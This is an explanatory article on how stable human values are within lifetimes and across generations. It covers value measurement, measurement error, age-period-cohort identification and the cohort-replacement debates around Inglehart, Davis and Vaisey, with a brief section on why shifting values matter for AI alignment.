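# How stable are human values across generations and within a lifetime?

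## What is a value, and in what senses can it be stable?

Human values are the broad goals that people treat as guides in life, such as security, freedom, success or care for others. After decades of study, psychologists, sociologists and political scientists still disagree about how much values change. Some hold that people form their values by early adulthood and keep them, so a society's values change mainly as its older members die. Others think adults keep revising theirs. The evidence comes mostly from questionnaires, which repeat the same questions with new samples or, in panel studies, follow the same people over time. Some also comes from experiments. The question now also matters to developers of AI systems, who want those systems to act on what people care about and need to know how long a description of people's values will stay accurate.

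Part of the disagreement is about words. Researchers use "value" for several different things, and "stable" for at least three.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

Suppose a voter named Maria cares a great deal about tradition. She keeps the customs of her family and church, and tradition also shapes how she raises her children, spends her holidays and judges politicians. Tradition is one of her values, meaning an abstract goal that guides her in many situations. Maria also disapproves of same-sex marriage. That is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. At the next election, one candidate promises to repeal the same-sex marriage law and cut pensions, and the other promises to leave both alone. Maria votes for the second. Her vote expresses a preference, a ranking of options, which researchers usually infer from a choice. Anyone who tried to infer her view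 of same-sex marriage from that vote, let alone her feeling for tradition, would get both wrong.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds in *Basic Human Values* that values carry emotion and that each person ranks them by importance. Attitudes, unlike values, can be negative as easily as positive, as Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) point out in *Attitudes and Values*. Attitudes also matter less to a person's sense of who they are.

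Values and attitudes are correlated. In 2002–3, more than 35,000 people across Europe rated their values and said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that people who prioritized tradition and conformity agreed less, while those who prioritized universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) or pleasure agreed more. But the link is loose enough that one can change without the other. Suppose Maria's niece marries a woman in church, and Maria comes to think that marriage is the custom worth keeping. Her attitude toward same-sex marriage has reversed, though she values tradition as much as before.

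People who share a value can also apply it differently. When Hanel and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to think of situations in which equality matters, some described treating all their children alike, some equal pay for women and men, and some the abolition of racism. It was rare for more than half the participants in a country to give the same example. So equality could keep its place in people's rankings for fifty years while the situations they associate with it change completely.

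### Attitudes as a stand-in for values

Much of the evidence on "value change" comes from answers to attitude questions. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, complained that survey researchers usually measure values with questions about religion, morality, politics or work. The best-known source is the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981 and now covers more than a hundred countries. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, took 40 "social value" items from it, including whether homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. By the definitions above, these items measure attitudes, and *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* describes the same survey as a source on beliefs and attitudes. Some researchers acknowledge the substitution. For example, a study of "core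 political values" in the European Social Survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023) describes its measures, including trust in parliament and whether migrants enrich a country's culture, as proxy variables.

The main danger of asking about particular things is that the answers change with current events. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short questionnaire in which respondents choose among four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say, and protecting free speech. The first two count as "materialist" and the last two as "postmaterialist". Schwartz cites a test by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" and got a substantially different number of materialists. The jobs version produces more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices version produces more when inflation is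 high. A fall in inflation could therefore look like a change in a population's values. Schwartz also notes that a member of an intolerant fringe group might choose free speech only because they fear the government.

Attitude data are still useful because they reach back further and cover more countries than any other data available. A trend in a single attitude is weak evidence of a change in the value behind it. The evidence is stronger when many attitudes that reflect the same value, but otherwise have little in common, all change together.

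### Schwartz's ten values

The main attempt to measure values directly goes back to the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who asked people to rank two lists of eighteen values, one of ultimate goals and one of ways of behaving (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*). Schwartz started from those lists and looked for an underlying theory. He reasoned that every human group has to meet its members' bodily needs, coordinate their dealings with one another, and keep itself going, and he derived ten basic values from these requirements. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

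| Region of the circle | Values, and what a person who holds them seeks |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Stimulation (novelty, excitement); self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature); benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) |
| Conservation | Tradition (keeping inherited customs); conformity (not upsetting others or breaking rules); security (safety and order) |
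| Self-enhancement | Power (status, control over people and resources); achievement (success by society's standards) |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism (pleasure) |

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two dimensions sum up the arrangement: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Opposing values conflict because they call for incompatible actions, even when the words for them aren't opposites. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, notes that freedom and obedience are not antonyms. But an employee whose boss gives an objectionable order can either comply, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction. Someone who prized both would repeatedly face such uncomfortable choices. Bardi and colleagues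 therefore expected that when one value becomes more important to a person, its neighbours gain a little importance too and its opposites lose some.

Researchers have found the circle in samples from 67 countries by Schwartz's count, and from more than 80 by the later count of Hanel and colleagues. It is harder to establish whether the ten values cover everything. In 18 countries, local researchers added values they thought were missing from the list, and Schwartz reports that the additions corresponded to the existing ten. A 2012 revision divides the circle into 19 values. People in most countries also rank the ten values in roughly the same order, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom.

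### How a questionnaire scores them

The European Social Survey has interviewed new samples of people in about thirty countries every two years since 2002. For many years it measured values using 21 short portraits of people, without mentioning the word "value" to respondents. One portrait describes a person who finds tradition important and tries to follow the customs of their religion or family. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

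As the German social science institute GESIS describes the scoring, the analyst first reverses the answers, so that 6 means "very much like me", and then averages the items for each value (three for universalism, two for each of the others). Because some people give high ratings to everything, the analyst then centres the scores by subtracting each person's average over all 21 items. The centred score measures how highly a person rates a value compared with their own average. If Maria scores 5.5 on tradition and averages 4.5 overall, her centred score is +1.0. A neighbour who also scores 5.5 on tradition but averages 5.5 overall gets zero.

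Centring suits a theory about relative importance, but it limits what a study can show about change. Each person's centred item scores add up to zero, so one value can rise only if another falls. A person who came to care equally more about everything would show no change. When a study of centred scores finds some values rising while others fall, centring explains part of that pattern, but it doesn't explain which values fall.

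The questionnaire used to measure values also changes. The European Social Survey introduced a new 20-item version with shorter, gender-neutral statements in its 2025–26 round. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, say its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, which breaks a series more than twenty years long. They met a more basic problem when testing the new version in Germany, where Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are in the present. The team added the word "now" to the instructions.

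### Three kinds of stability

In this invented example, researchers question three people twice, ten years apart, and score them from 1 to 6 on two values, without centring the scores.

| | Security, first survey | Security, ten years on | Achievement, first survey | Achievement, ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bram | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

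Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the average importance a group gives to a value. The average for security is 4 both times, so it shows no mean-level change. All three people have changed, though, and Anna has gone from caring most about it to caring least. The average for achievement has risen by one point.

Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another on a value. Researchers measure it as a correlation between two dates, where 1 means that everyone kept their place and 0 means that the first ranking does not predict the second. For achievement it is 1, because Anna still leads Bram and Bram still leads Carla, although all three scores have changed. For security it is −0.5. Bardi and colleagues warn that psychologists have relied on high correlations as evidence that values are stable, even though a whole group may have shifted together.

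Profile stability is how far one person's own ordering of values stays the same. Bram and Carla put security above achievement on both occasions, but Anna swapped the two values. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates the difference between the two correlations. Rank-order stability concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, while profile stability concerns whether he always values tradition more than benevolence.

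A repeated cross-section, in which a new sample answers the same questions each time, provides only the measure in the bottom row of the table, so it would show no change in security. The other two measures require a panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) is unusual in reporting all three for the same Dutch adults over twelve years.

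### Measurement error

Even a panel can mislead, because people's answers measure their values imperfectly. People misread a portrait, hesitate between two boxes, or answer in a bad mood. Researchers usually treat each score as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from differences in their true scores.

Imagine that true differences account for two-thirds of the variance in a value score and error for one-third, and that nobody changes at all between two surveys. The true scores are identical both times. The errors are fresh, and they reshuffle people who stand close together. The correlation between the two dates comes out at 0.67, though every value stayed exactly where it was. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives in full, covers the general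 case:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability at first date × reliability at second date)

A reliability of about two-thirds is realistic for survey questions that aren't factual. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites Alwin's analysis of the US General Social Survey, which found an average reliability of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the rest. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, found that 133 of that survey's 293 core items had a reliability of 0.70 or above, and that facts were generally measured more reliably than opinions. Schwartz reports retesting two groups of students on the value portraits. In Israel, the correlations after two weeks ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. In Germany, the correlations after six weeks ranged from 0.62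 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement. Few people's values can have changed much in two weeks, so most of the shortfall from 1 is presumably measurement error.

Measurement error can make values look less stable than they are. Bardi and colleagues quote a correlation of around 0.60 over two years for people going through no particular upheaval. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.67, and people's rankings relative to one another would have changed a fair amount. If the reliability were 0.7, the true correlation would be 0.86, and most people would have kept roughly the same rank.

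Measurement error affects averages much less, because random errors cancel out in a large sample. It affects profile stability at least as much as rank order, since a profile rests on a handful of noisy scores from one person. Error can also make people look more consistent than they are, as when a respondent misunderstands a question in the same way both times. The formula doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that errors at the two dates are unrelated.

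### Why a moving target matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and care about. Developers do this partly by training a system on people's judgements of its answers and partly by writing down how it should behave. Both methods record what some group of people thought at one time. If their values later change, a system trained on that record will still follow the old ones. Frequent updates are not a simple fix, because a change in people's judgements may reflect a changed value, a changed attitude towards one thing, or a mistake.

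The kind of stability that matters for an AI system depends on whose values it is supposed to follow. A value model is the system's representation of what a person or a group cares about. A value model built from the average security score of Anna, Bram and Carla would still be accurate ten years later, but separate models of each person would all be out of date.

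## How can the effects of ageing, the times and the generation be told apart?

Suppose a survey in 2000 scores people's conservatism from 0 to 100, and 70-year-olds average 70 while 30-year-olds average 50. People may grow more conservative as they get older, which researchers call an age effect. Or the 70-year-olds may have grown up in a more conservative society and kept its outlook, which would be a cohort effect. There are also period effects, in which something about the times shifts everyone's answers. A period effect can't by itself create a gap between two age groups in a single year, because it moves both equally, but it could explain a change in scores when the survey is repeated.

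If ageing alone produces the gap, the 30-year-olds of 2000 will score 70 by 2040 and society will stay as conservative as it was. If the gap comes only from differences between generations, they will still score 50 in 2040, and society will have become less conservative as older generations died.

Now suppose researchers repeat the survey in 2020, with these invented results:

| | Score in 2000 | Score in 2020 |
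|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | 50 (born 1970) | 40 (born 1990) |
| Age 50 | 60 (born 1950) | 50 (born 1970) |
| Age 70 | 70 (born 1930) | 60 (born 1950) |

People born in 1970 scored 50 both times, and people born in 1950 scored 60 both times. These scores could mean that generations differ and nobody changes, or that each year ageing makes everyone half a point more conservative while the times make everyone half a point less conservative. In the second case, the two effects would cancel out in each person's life.

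### Why more data does not help

The difficulty comes from an identity:

birth year = survey year − age

Anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third. Suppose each of the three has a straight-line effect on the score, with slopes *a*, *p* and *c*:

score = constant + *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

If we add any number *k* to the age and cohort slopes and subtract it from the period slope, the predicted score changes by *k* × (age − survey year + birth year). Age equals survey year minus birth year, so the bracket is always zero and every prediction stays the same whatever the value of *k*. The next table applies this to the invented survey, with *k* at +0.5 in the second row and −0.5 in the third.

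| | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only generations differ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ageing and the times cancel out | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| People grow less conservative with age | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

All three rows reproduce all six scores. For example, the 70-year-olds of 2020 are 40 years older than the 30-year-olds of 2000, answered 20 years later and were born 20 years earlier. The first row adds 10 points for their birth year. The second adds 20 points for age and subtracts 10 for the times. The third subtracts 20 for age, then adds 10 for the times and 20 for birth year. Each row gives them a score of 60.

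Researchers call this the identification problem. A bigger sample doesn't help, and *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population.

Fosse and Winship (2019) note in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that the forecasts also agree as long as all the trends continue in straight lines. They differ once a trend changes. If the drift of the times stopped in 2020, people in the first row would stay as they were, those in the second would start becoming half a point more conservative each year, and those in the third would start becoming half a point less conservative each year.

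Outside knowledge can sometimes separate the three effects. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, analysed whether Americans had lived on a farm at age 16. The share who had fell by about half a percentage point with each later birth year and hardly changed within a cohort. This decline can be attributed to generation because people can't change where they lived at 16. Without that knowledge, the same figures could also reflect an increase with age cancelled out by an equal decrease over time. Values don't allow the same certainty, because whether adults' values change is itself in dispute.

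The data do fix certain combinations of the slopes. In the invented survey, the age and period slopes must add up to 0, and the period and cohort slopes to −0.5. The data also show departures from a straight line. If concern for security jumped at every age in one year and then fell back, the jump would have to be a period effect, because an age effect would reach different cohorts in different years. Even these conclusions depend on the assumption that the three effects add up, so that the times affect people of every age equally. That assumption conflicts with a common theory in research on values, that events affect the young more than the old. Davis mentions that a cohort effect can itself be understood as a lasting effect of the times on people at an impressionable age.

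### Hierarchical models

Any method that reports three separate slopes has to add an assumption. According to Fosse and Winship, the most common approach is to leave out one of the three variables, often without saying so. This assumes that the missing variable has no effect. Researchers can test part of that assumption by checking whether the variable produces any bends, but they can't test whether its slope is zero.

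The sociologists Yang Yang and Kenneth Land proposed a more elaborate approach in 2006, the hierarchical age-period-cohort model. It fits a smooth curve for age and treats each survey year and each birth cohort as a random departure from that curve. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, describes the version for opinion surveys, in which the analyst compares the variation between periods with the variation between cohorts. Yang and Land argued that treating age differently from period and cohort removes the identification problem.

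*The hierarchical age–period–cohort model* (Bell and Jones, 2017) explains why the model doesn't reliably separate the three effects. The fitting procedure keeps the random departures for periods and cohorts as small as possible. Bell and Jones examined a study of obesity in the United States whose surveys covered 26 years but whose respondents' birth years covered 95. A trend of one point a year would spread the departures over 95 points if assigned to cohorts, but over only 26 if assigned to periods. The procedure therefore tends to assign the trend to periods, and it tilts the age curve to compensate.

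To test this explanation, Bell and Jones refitted the model to the same health survey. With the full data, they found a steady rise in obesity across periods and almost none across cohorts, as the original study had. They then fitted it to slices of the data that each covered only ten birth years but all 39 years of surveys then available. On these slices, the same model attributed the rise to cohorts and showed no trend across periods.

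Defenders of the model, led by Eric Reither, replied that exactly straight trends don't occur in real life and that fit statistics can show when the model is safe to use. The critics have the better argument, because a nearly straight trend causes almost the same trouble as a straight one, and fit statistics can detect only the bends in a trend. Fosse and Winship also got flat cohort trends when they applied the model to party identification, trust in other people and vocabulary. A study of values that uses the model on ordinary repeated surveys may therefore report that generations hardly matter because the method nearly assumes it. Other assumptions can exaggerate the differences between generations. *Beyond age and generations (2025)* suggests that strong identification assumptions made several period effects on personality look like cohort differences.

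### Bounds on the slopes

Fosse and Winship prefer that researchers state what seems safe to assume about the slopes of the three effects, then report every solution that fits those assumptions rather than a single answer.

In the invented survey, one might assume that ageing doesn't make people less conservative and that later generations aren't more conservative than earlier ones. The first assumption means the age slope can't be below 0. The second means it can't be above +0.5, because the cohort slope equals the age slope minus 0.5 and would then be positive. Together they rule out the third row of the table and leave the first two, along with everything between them. Under these assumptions, the times didn't make people more conservative, but they may have made people less conservative or had no effect.

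Assumptions about the shape of a curve can narrow the range further. Suppose that between ages 35 and 40 an outcome falls by 2 points relative to its straight-line trend with age. If the outcome never actually falls with age, that trend must rise by at least 2 points over those five years. Fosse and Winship got narrow bounds for homicide in the United States just by assuming that the rate rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood. Few values have such a well-established age pattern.

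The approach has nonetheless spread to research on attitudes. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* applies it to German views on working mothers, and *A Bounding Approach to Age–Period–Cohort Analysis* to public concern about crime in Germany. The approach lets readers see the assumptions and reject them, but they also need to check how much of the conclusion was assumed. For example, *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China (2026)* fixes the direction of all three slopes in advance, so only their sizes can count as findings.

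Another strategy is to measure the causes that age, period or cohort stand for. If researchers measured everything through which the times affect an outcome, such as unemployment and the tone of the news, they could estimate the period effect directly and then derive the age and cohort slopes. However, it is hard to imagine a complete list of those causes for something as broad as a person's values.

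### Why a panel is not enough

A panel study follows the same people over time, so their birth years stay fixed. It doesn't separate the effects of ageing from those of the times, because people get older only as the calendar moves on. As the psychologist Julia Rohrer wrote in the LIFE Newsletter (2025), "it takes a year to age a year". If the members of a panel become more concerned with security between 2000 and 2020, they may have changed because they are 20 years older or because the world became more frightening.

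Rohrer illustrates this with simulated data in which she set the true slopes to +0.4 for age, −0.3 for period and +0.5 for cohort. A panel would show a rise of 0.1 a year, which is the age slope plus the period slope. A single survey would show a fall of 0.1 for each year of age, which is the age slope minus the cohort slope. A researcher with only the panel would underestimate the effect of ageing by three-quarters, and one with only the single survey would get its direction wrong. Adding more cohorts to the panel wouldn't help, since they all age at the same rate.

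Panels are still essential because they measure the sum of the age and period effects, which is often what one wants to know. A panel can show whether adults' values change without showing why. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) takes a similarly descriptive approach to repeated surveys, comparing how different cohorts develop over time instead of trying to isolate the effects of age, period and cohort.

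### Splitting a trend in two

The sociologist Glen Firebaugh devised a simpler calculation for repeated surveys. It divides a change in the population's average into change within cohorts and cohort replacement, the change that comes from older people dying and younger people entering the adult population. The analyst first runs a regression that predicts the outcome from survey year and birth year, and then multiplies:

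change within cohorts = slope for survey year × years between the first and last surveys

cohort replacement = slope for birth year × change in the average birth year

If the invented survey had equal numbers at each age, the average score would have fallen from 60 to 50. The slope for survey year is 0, because no cohort changed. The slope for birth year is −0.5, and the average birth year moved from 1950 to 1970. Cohort replacement therefore accounts for the whole fall (−0.5 × 20 = −10 points).

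Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used this method on American surveys from 1973 to 2018 and attributed 27.2 points of the rise in acceptance to change within cohorts and 17.4 to replacement. They caution that the method doesn't solve the identification problem, because each part still includes some effect of age. In the invented survey, if the effects of ageing and the times cancel out, as in the second row of slopes, birth year has no lasting effect on anyone, yet the method still attributes all 10 points to replacement. The arithmetic is correct, since the people who died were more conservative than those who replaced them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that upbringing had fixed their views.

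Ageing can shift a population's average values only if the population's average age changes. Davis found that the average age of respondents to the American General Social Survey, which has run since 1972, barely changed up to 2008. When average age is stable, a trend in average values comes from the times, from differences between generations, or from both.

### How fast replacement can work

The speed of replacement depends on how many people enter and leave the adult population each year and how much they differ. If nobody already in the population changes their mind, then:

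yearly change in the average = share replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

Suppose 2 percent of adults are replaced each year, and 70 percent of newcomers support some policy compared with 30 percent of the people they replace. Support then rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points a year, or 8 points in a decade. At that rate, going from 30 to 70 percent support would take 50 years. The 2 percent is a round figure and slightly high. Someone who becomes an adult at 18 and dies at 80 is an adult for 62 years, which implies a turnover of about 1.6 percent a year in a stable population without migration.

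If 2 percent of the population turns over each year, replacement alone can raise support for a policy by at most 2 points a year, even if every newcomer supports it and every leaver opposed it. A faster rise means that people already in the population changed their answers. A slower rise can require this too. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that acceptance of same-sex relationships rose by 1.9 points a year after 2004. Replacement alone could produce that rise only if acceptance differed by 95 points between newcomers and leavers.

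*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* concludes that cultures that change mainly through generational replacement must change more slowly than simple models of people learning from one another imply. Such change is also easier to predict. Most of the adults of 2040 are already alive, and Davis notes that their average birth year can be forecast a decade or two ahead. If people keep the values they formed when young, a society's average values will keep shifting for decades after new adults stop differing from those who came of age just before them.

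## Do values change because new generations replace old ones?

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, revisited his 1971 prediction that Western Europeans would slowly come to care less about order and prices and more about free speech and having a say, even if few adults changed their values permanently. He expected this because people who had grown up poor would die and be replaced by people who had grown up in the prosperity after the Second World War. This is still the best-known theory of value change through cohort replacement.

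### Scarcity and early experience

The first of the theory's two hypotheses, the scarcity hypothesis, is that people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. Almost everyone would like freedom, but someone who worries about food or safety puts those first. Once survival seems assured, people give more weight to belonging, esteem and self-expression. Inglehart compares this to diminishing marginal utility, the principle in economics that each extra unit of a good benefits its owner less than the one before.

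If the scarcity hypothesis worked alone, values would rise and fall with the economy. But according to the socialisation hypothesis, which is also part of the theory, people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions of their youth and change little afterwards. A woman who grew up hungry in the 1930s would still put economic security first in 1970, however comfortable she had become. The theory therefore predicts a long delay between economic change and a shift in a society's values. Children of a boom start to vote 15 or 20 years after it begins, and they take decades more to become a majority.

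According to the theory, people's values depend on how secure they felt when young, which depends on more than income. A welfare state, for example, can make people with modest incomes feel secure. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Nobody surveyed the children of 1910 about their sense of security, so researchers have to use income and education instead.

The usual test is Inglehart's questionnaire, in which respondents choose two of four goals. Those who choose both materialist goals count as materialists, those who choose both postmaterialist goals count as postmaterialists, and everyone else is "mixed". Researchers subtract the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists to get an index from −100 to +100. In the European surveys, about half of respondents or more are mixed, so the index compares two groups that together make up about half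 the sample or less.

### The same cohorts, 1970 to 2006

In 1970 surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older. Among those under 25, who were born after the Second World War, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

A single survey couldn't show whether this gap came from ageing or from generational differences, so Inglehart followed each cohort through later surveys up to 2006. The cohorts' scores rose and fell with the economy but did not drift towards materialism, and most cohorts ended slightly more postmaterialist than they began. Meanwhile, the populations as a whole went from four materialists for every postmaterialist in the early 1970s to slightly more postmaterialists than materialists by 2006. In the United States, the balance shifted from three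 materialists for every postmaterialist to two postmaterialists for every materialist.

Inglehart concludes that there is no evidence whatever of an effect of ageing. That is too strong, since a flat line shows only that the effects of ageing and of changing times added up to roughly zero. By his own scarcity hypothesis, decades of economic growth should have moved adults towards postmaterialism, and ageing could have moved them back. He has better evidence from poor countries whose economies had grown little in fifty years, where old and young were about equally likely to hold traditional values. If getting older made people traditional, the old should have been more traditional than the young in those countries too.

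The theory also explains why the shift slowed. By 2006 all the cohorts born after the war had similar scores, and the gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts was less than half what it had been in 1970. Inglehart points to stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, which left the youngest cohorts no more secure growing up than the ones just before them. He expected generational replacement to keep increasing postmaterialism for about two more decades, until the pre-war cohorts were gone, and then to have no further effect unless security rose again.

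### Did adults change as well?

Tormos (2012), in *Valores postmaterialistas y aprendizaje político adulto*, analyzed the same six countries' surveys up to 1999 and reached a different conclusion. He used a calculation that Inglehart and Paul Abramson had devised, which assumes that nobody dies or comes of age after 1970. Each cohort keeps its 1970 share of the population, and the analyst uses its actual score for each later year. If the population's average rises, adults' values must have changed.

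Between 1970 and 1984, the score of the frozen population, which leaves out generational replacement, did not rise, while the real population's score rose 0.63 points a year. Abramson and Inglehart took this as proof that replacement drove the change. When Tormos extended the series to 1999, the frozen population's score rose too. He fitted straight lines to both series and found a rise of 26.8 points in the real population, compared with 16.9 to 20.5 in four versions of the frozen one. On those figures, change within cohorts accounts for 63 to 76 percent of the shift.

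Inglehart treats period effects as temporary shocks, mainly from inflation, that cancel out over time. Tormos argues that they can also follow a trend, because adults may adjust steadily if life becomes steadily more secure. He estimated that each extra percentage point of inflation lowered the index by about 0.9 points in the real population and about 0.6 in the frozen ones, controlling for the index's level in the previous survey. The frozen populations with the most old people responded least, which suggests that people keep learning throughout life, but more slowly as they age. On this view, a cohort effect is an earlier period effect that some people experienced when they were young.

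That is a sensible account of how people learn, but the 63 to 76 percent depends heavily on the straight lines. Here are the index scores that Tormos reports for four cohorts in selected years:

| Born | 1970 | 1981 | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916–25 | −31 | −46 | −21 | −38 |
| 1926–35 | −28 | −42 | −14 | −31 |
| 1936–45 | −19 | −35 | −7 | −13 |
| 1946–54 | +4 | −27 | +3 | −12 |

All four cohorts became much more materialist by 1981, moved back towards postmaterialism by 1989, and became more materialist again in the 1990s. A straight line fitted to these figures slopes upwards because the low point for postmaterialism came early, but only one of the four cohorts was more postmaterialist in 1999 than in 1970. If every cohort had stayed at its 1970 size, postmaterialism in the whole population would have risen about 4 points between those two years, compared with the actual rise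 of 15. On that comparison, change within cohorts would explain about a quarter of the shift. All of that quarter comes from people born before 1916, who made up only about 1 percent of the sample by 1999.

Another problem with the higher estimates is that they count the effect of removing some older cohorts as adults changing. To avoid relying on tiny groups of very old people, Tormos dropped cohorts from some versions of the frozen population once they had shrunk below a certain size. These cohorts were among the most materialist, so removing them raises the average even if nobody changes.

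Comparing two years can be misleading because the index can move sharply in a short time, as it did in Italy, where it fell by 10 points between 1997 and 1999. But Inglehart's longer series also shows little net movement within cohorts, so his case is stronger on the long-run trend.

The table still fits poorly with a theory of fixed values. Between 1981 and 1989 every cohort moved by 25 to 30 points, not much less than the 35-point gap between the oldest and youngest of these cohorts in 1970. Much of this swing probably reflects the questionnaire's sensitivity to inflation, since basic values are unlikely to change so much in eight years. The cohorts stayed in the same order throughout, as the socialisation hypothesis predicts.

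Adults clearly did change some of their attitudes. In 1981, 44 percent of people in five of these countries said that homosexuality is never justifiable, including 34 percent of those aged 18 to 24 and 75 percent of those aged 65 or older. By 2006 the overall figure was 21 percent. Suppose half the adults of 2006 had been adults in 1981 and had kept their views. Even if they had all been as tolerant as the youngest group, they would have accounted for 17 of those 21 points, so only about 8 percent of the younger half could have held this view. Inglehart accepts that replacement was not the only cause. Tormos reports that in a larger group of rich countries, change within cohorts outweighed replacement for attitudes to homosexuality and for religious values and practices.

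### A wider range of American attitudes

The postmaterialism index uses four items, one of them about prices. The American General Social Survey covers far more topics, and Davis tested 178 of its variables from 1975 to 2008. For each variable, he estimated the effect of birth year among people of the same age and the effect of age among people born in the same year. Both estimates also include any effect of when the survey was taken, so he compared their sizes and did not treat either as a pure effect of birth year or age.

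Age, birth year and survey year together explained less than 1 percent of the differences between people on 61 of the variables, including party identification and views on abortion and the death penalty. So Americans can argue about an issue for decades even though views on it differ very little between old and young, or between 1975 and 2008.

That left 117 variables. Birth year clearly mattered more for 33 of them and age for 27, while neither clearly mattered more for the other 57. The variables that depended on age were mostly about household size, work and sex. But of the 34 attitudes among the 117 variables, 16 depended mainly on birth year and only one on age (approval of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16). Many of the 16 are part of familiar liberal trends, such as growing support for free speech and legal marijuana. Later generations were also more mistrustful, however, and less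 inclined to think other people are fair or helpful.

The variables most closely tied to birth year also changed most over the period, with a correlation of 0.87. Davis concluded that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change. For attitudes, the evidence against ageing is stronger than the evidence against period effects, because the results for half of the 34 attitudes were too close to decide and his method provides only indirect evidence of period effects.

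Replacement also changes values faster in some periods than in others. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, an analysis of 42 items from the same survey in the 1970s and 1980s, found that Americans born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than those born earlier. It predicted that replacement would make the country more liberal, but more slowly than before. Inglehart later made a similar prediction about postmaterialism in Europe.

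### Measuring durability

Vaisey and Lizardo (2016), in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, used the survey to compare two theories. In what Vaisey later called the active updating model, adults revise their outlook as the culture around them changes, and the revisions last. Opinion should then differ mainly between survey years. In the settled dispositions model, adults fluctuate around a baseline acquired early in life, so opinion should differ mainly between birth cohorts.

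They analysed 164 items from 1972 to 2014, using the hierarchical approach that Vaisey describes. Their measure of "cultural durability" is the cohorts' share of the variation over time:

durability = variance between cohorts ÷ (variance between cohorts + variance between survey years)

If the variance between cohorts is 6 and the variance between survey years is 2, durability is 0.75.

Vaisey and Lizardo conclude that, after allowing for age, a person's birth year predicts what they think better than the year of the interview does. This was true of most items, especially those connected with values and morality. Attitudes towards legal and political institutions were less durable, perhaps because they depend on who is in office and how well things are going.

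According to *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Vaisey attributes about 85 percent of the change to cohort replacement.

Bell and Jones found that hierarchical models tend to attribute too much change to survey years. This bias works against Vaisey and Lizardo's conclusion, which makes their conclusion more credible, but another feature of the method makes it less credible.

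The formula, however, is biased towards cohort effects. If support for a policy rises by the same amount with each later survey year as with each later birth year, and the average age of the population stays constant, then changes affecting all cohorts and cohort replacement contribute equally to the rise. But 42 years of surveys include people whose birth years span about 110 years, so cohort effects vary over a much wider range. The durability score is therefore 110² ÷ (110² + 42²), or 0.87, even though replacement accounts for only half the change. A high score is good evidence that generations differ, but it overstates how much of the change in the average came from generational replacement.

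Gay rights are the main exception that Vaisey names. He suggests that an issue's prominence in social life can override the usual pattern. This fits with Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimate that Americans' growing acceptance of same-sex relationships came more from change within cohorts than from cohort replacement.

Change caused by slow generational replacement can also look sudden. Vaisey and Lizardo suggest that private opinion may shift gradually for years until a public event makes the shift obvious to everyone. Norms and public arguments can then change quickly, even though few individuals have changed their minds. They expect people's beliefs about what others think to respond to current conditions much more than people's own opinions do, though the survey could not test this.

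### Evidence from novels

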